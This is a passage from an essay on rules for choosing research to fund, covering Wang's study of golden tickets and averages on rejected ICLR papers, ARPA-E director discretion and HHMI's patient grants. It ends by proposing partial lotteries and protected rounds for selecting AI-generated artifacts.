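Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. ICLR publishes each reviewer's score even for rejected papers, and many of those papers later appear elsewhere, so Wang could see how often other researchers cited them. Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have taken with 10% more places. One rule chose the papers with the highest average scores. Another imitated a golden ticket by choosing papers whose highest score was far above the second highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. The table compares each rule with a lottery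 among all the rejected papers, in percentiles of citations after two years.

| Rule | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement (variance) | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Simulated golden ticket | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The papers with the highest averages ended up 7.75 percentile points above those with a lone supporter (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09), and the simulated ticket did no better than the lottery. The gap slightly overstates the disadvantage of golden tickets, because Wang's adjustment made the simulated ticket ignore the average, while a real reviewer could use a ticket on a paper that the others also thought was decent.

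A second comparison avoids this problem. Wang paired rejected papers that had the same average score, where only one of the two had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Across 698 pairs, the papers with such a supporter were just 0.17 percentile points ahead in citations (−2.60 to 2.76). This gives little sign that supporters knew something about a paper's later citations that the average score didn't reflect.

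Wang warns that average citations are a poor measure of the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are for. If a rule picks 100 papers and one of them founds a new field instead of finishing in the middle of the ranking, the average percentile rises by only half a point, which is far too little for this study to detect. Wang also could not find a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Real tickets are scarce, so a reviewer who has only one may save it for a proposal they have thought about hard, whereas conference reviewers can give high scores freely.

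The US government wants to try golden tickets anyway. According to COSSA's *White House Issues 'Golden Age of Science' Report and 2028 Research Priorities*, a White House report recommended them in 2026, and the technology directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) is already piloting them. NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials across the whole foundation. NSF has also set up an Office of Metascience to test new initiatives and expand or drop them depending on the results. Given Wang's results, the office could also fund the proposals with the next-highest average scores and compare them with those funded by golden tickets. It would have to track exceptional results as well as averages, which could take a decade.

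### Directors with discretion and patient grants

Even without a special rule, a programme director can choose to fund proposals that reviewers disagree about. At ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology, directors choose projects after reading the reviews. Wang cites a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney, which found that the directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers and proposals that reviewers called creative. The chosen projects did not do significantly worse in the short term. This suggests that a funder can let one person take such risks without obvious harm, though it isn't evidence that doing so leads to more breakthroughs. The directors also help manage the projects, so good management may have made up for some poor choices.

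The last rule in the table changes the risks scientists are willing to take, not how reviewers judge their work. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute gives its investigators long appointments and a lot of freedom, and it tolerates early failure. NIH grants are shorter, fund a specified project and are hard to renew without results. The Howard Hughes investigators produced more highly cited papers, but also more flops. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can lead to more exceptional work.

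The institute had still picked its investigators because it expected great things of them. The researchers matched the two groups on their earlier records, but the institute may have seen promise that the records didn't show. Its investigators also had prestige and generous budgets, either of which could explain some of their success. NSF plans to study whether the length of an award affects the quality and ambition of the results, which could provide a better test. Granted's *NSF Grants* (2026), a company blog, reports that the plans include awards of five years or more. If NSF assigned some of the longer awards at random, it could separate the effect of longer funding from the effect of picking good people.

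Patience and selection also depend on each other. A patient funder whose reviewers reject every strange proposal will be patient only with ordinary ones.

### Choosing among AI-generated artifacts

None of these studies tested the rules on artifacts made by AI, so using them there is a proposal. The partial lottery is the easiest rule to copy. A developer could use an automatic check to remove artifacts that don't work, use human ratings to fill most of the places in the next round of the search, and fill the rest at random from the other artifacts that passed the check.

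Suppose a system produces 1,000 working artifacts per round and keeps 100 for further development. Twenty of the 1,000 are valuable but so strange that raters always reject them. If ratings fill all 100 places, the system loses all twenty. If ratings fill 90 places and a random draw from the rest fills ten, the system keeps one of these strange artifacts about once every four or five rounds. In exchange, the artifacts that raters ranked 91st to 100th lose their guaranteed places.

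The automatic check has to reject random static, or the draw will mostly select static. The check also mustn't depend on resemblance to earlier work, or it will bring back the bias that the draw was supposed to avoid.

A draw also does little good if raters can discard the artifact in the next round. The developer would need to copy the patient grants too, by protecting each drawn artifact and its descendants for several rounds. Protected artifacts take up places, so with ten places and five rounds of protection, only two new artifacts can enter per round, and the search would keep a valuable strange one about every 23 rounds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly a strange artifact's value becomes clear.

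Golden tickets would be harder to copy in ordinary preference feedback, where a single person often judges each pair of outputs, so there may be no panel to overrule. A developer would have to show the same artifacts to several raters and let each save one per session, ideally with a written reason. Wang's results suggest the developer should also try giving those places to the artifacts with the next-highest average ratings. Raters who spend a few seconds on each artifact are also less likely than a grant reviewer to know something the others have missed.

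AI developers can sometimes test for bias faster than funders can. A funder that tested its reviewers by funding a random sample of low-scoring proposals would wait years for the results. Where a simulator or another outside test can measure quality, a developer could run the same check on thousands of randomly drawn artifacts within days. If raters had underrated the strange ones, the developer could correct the reward model instead of relying on random selection.
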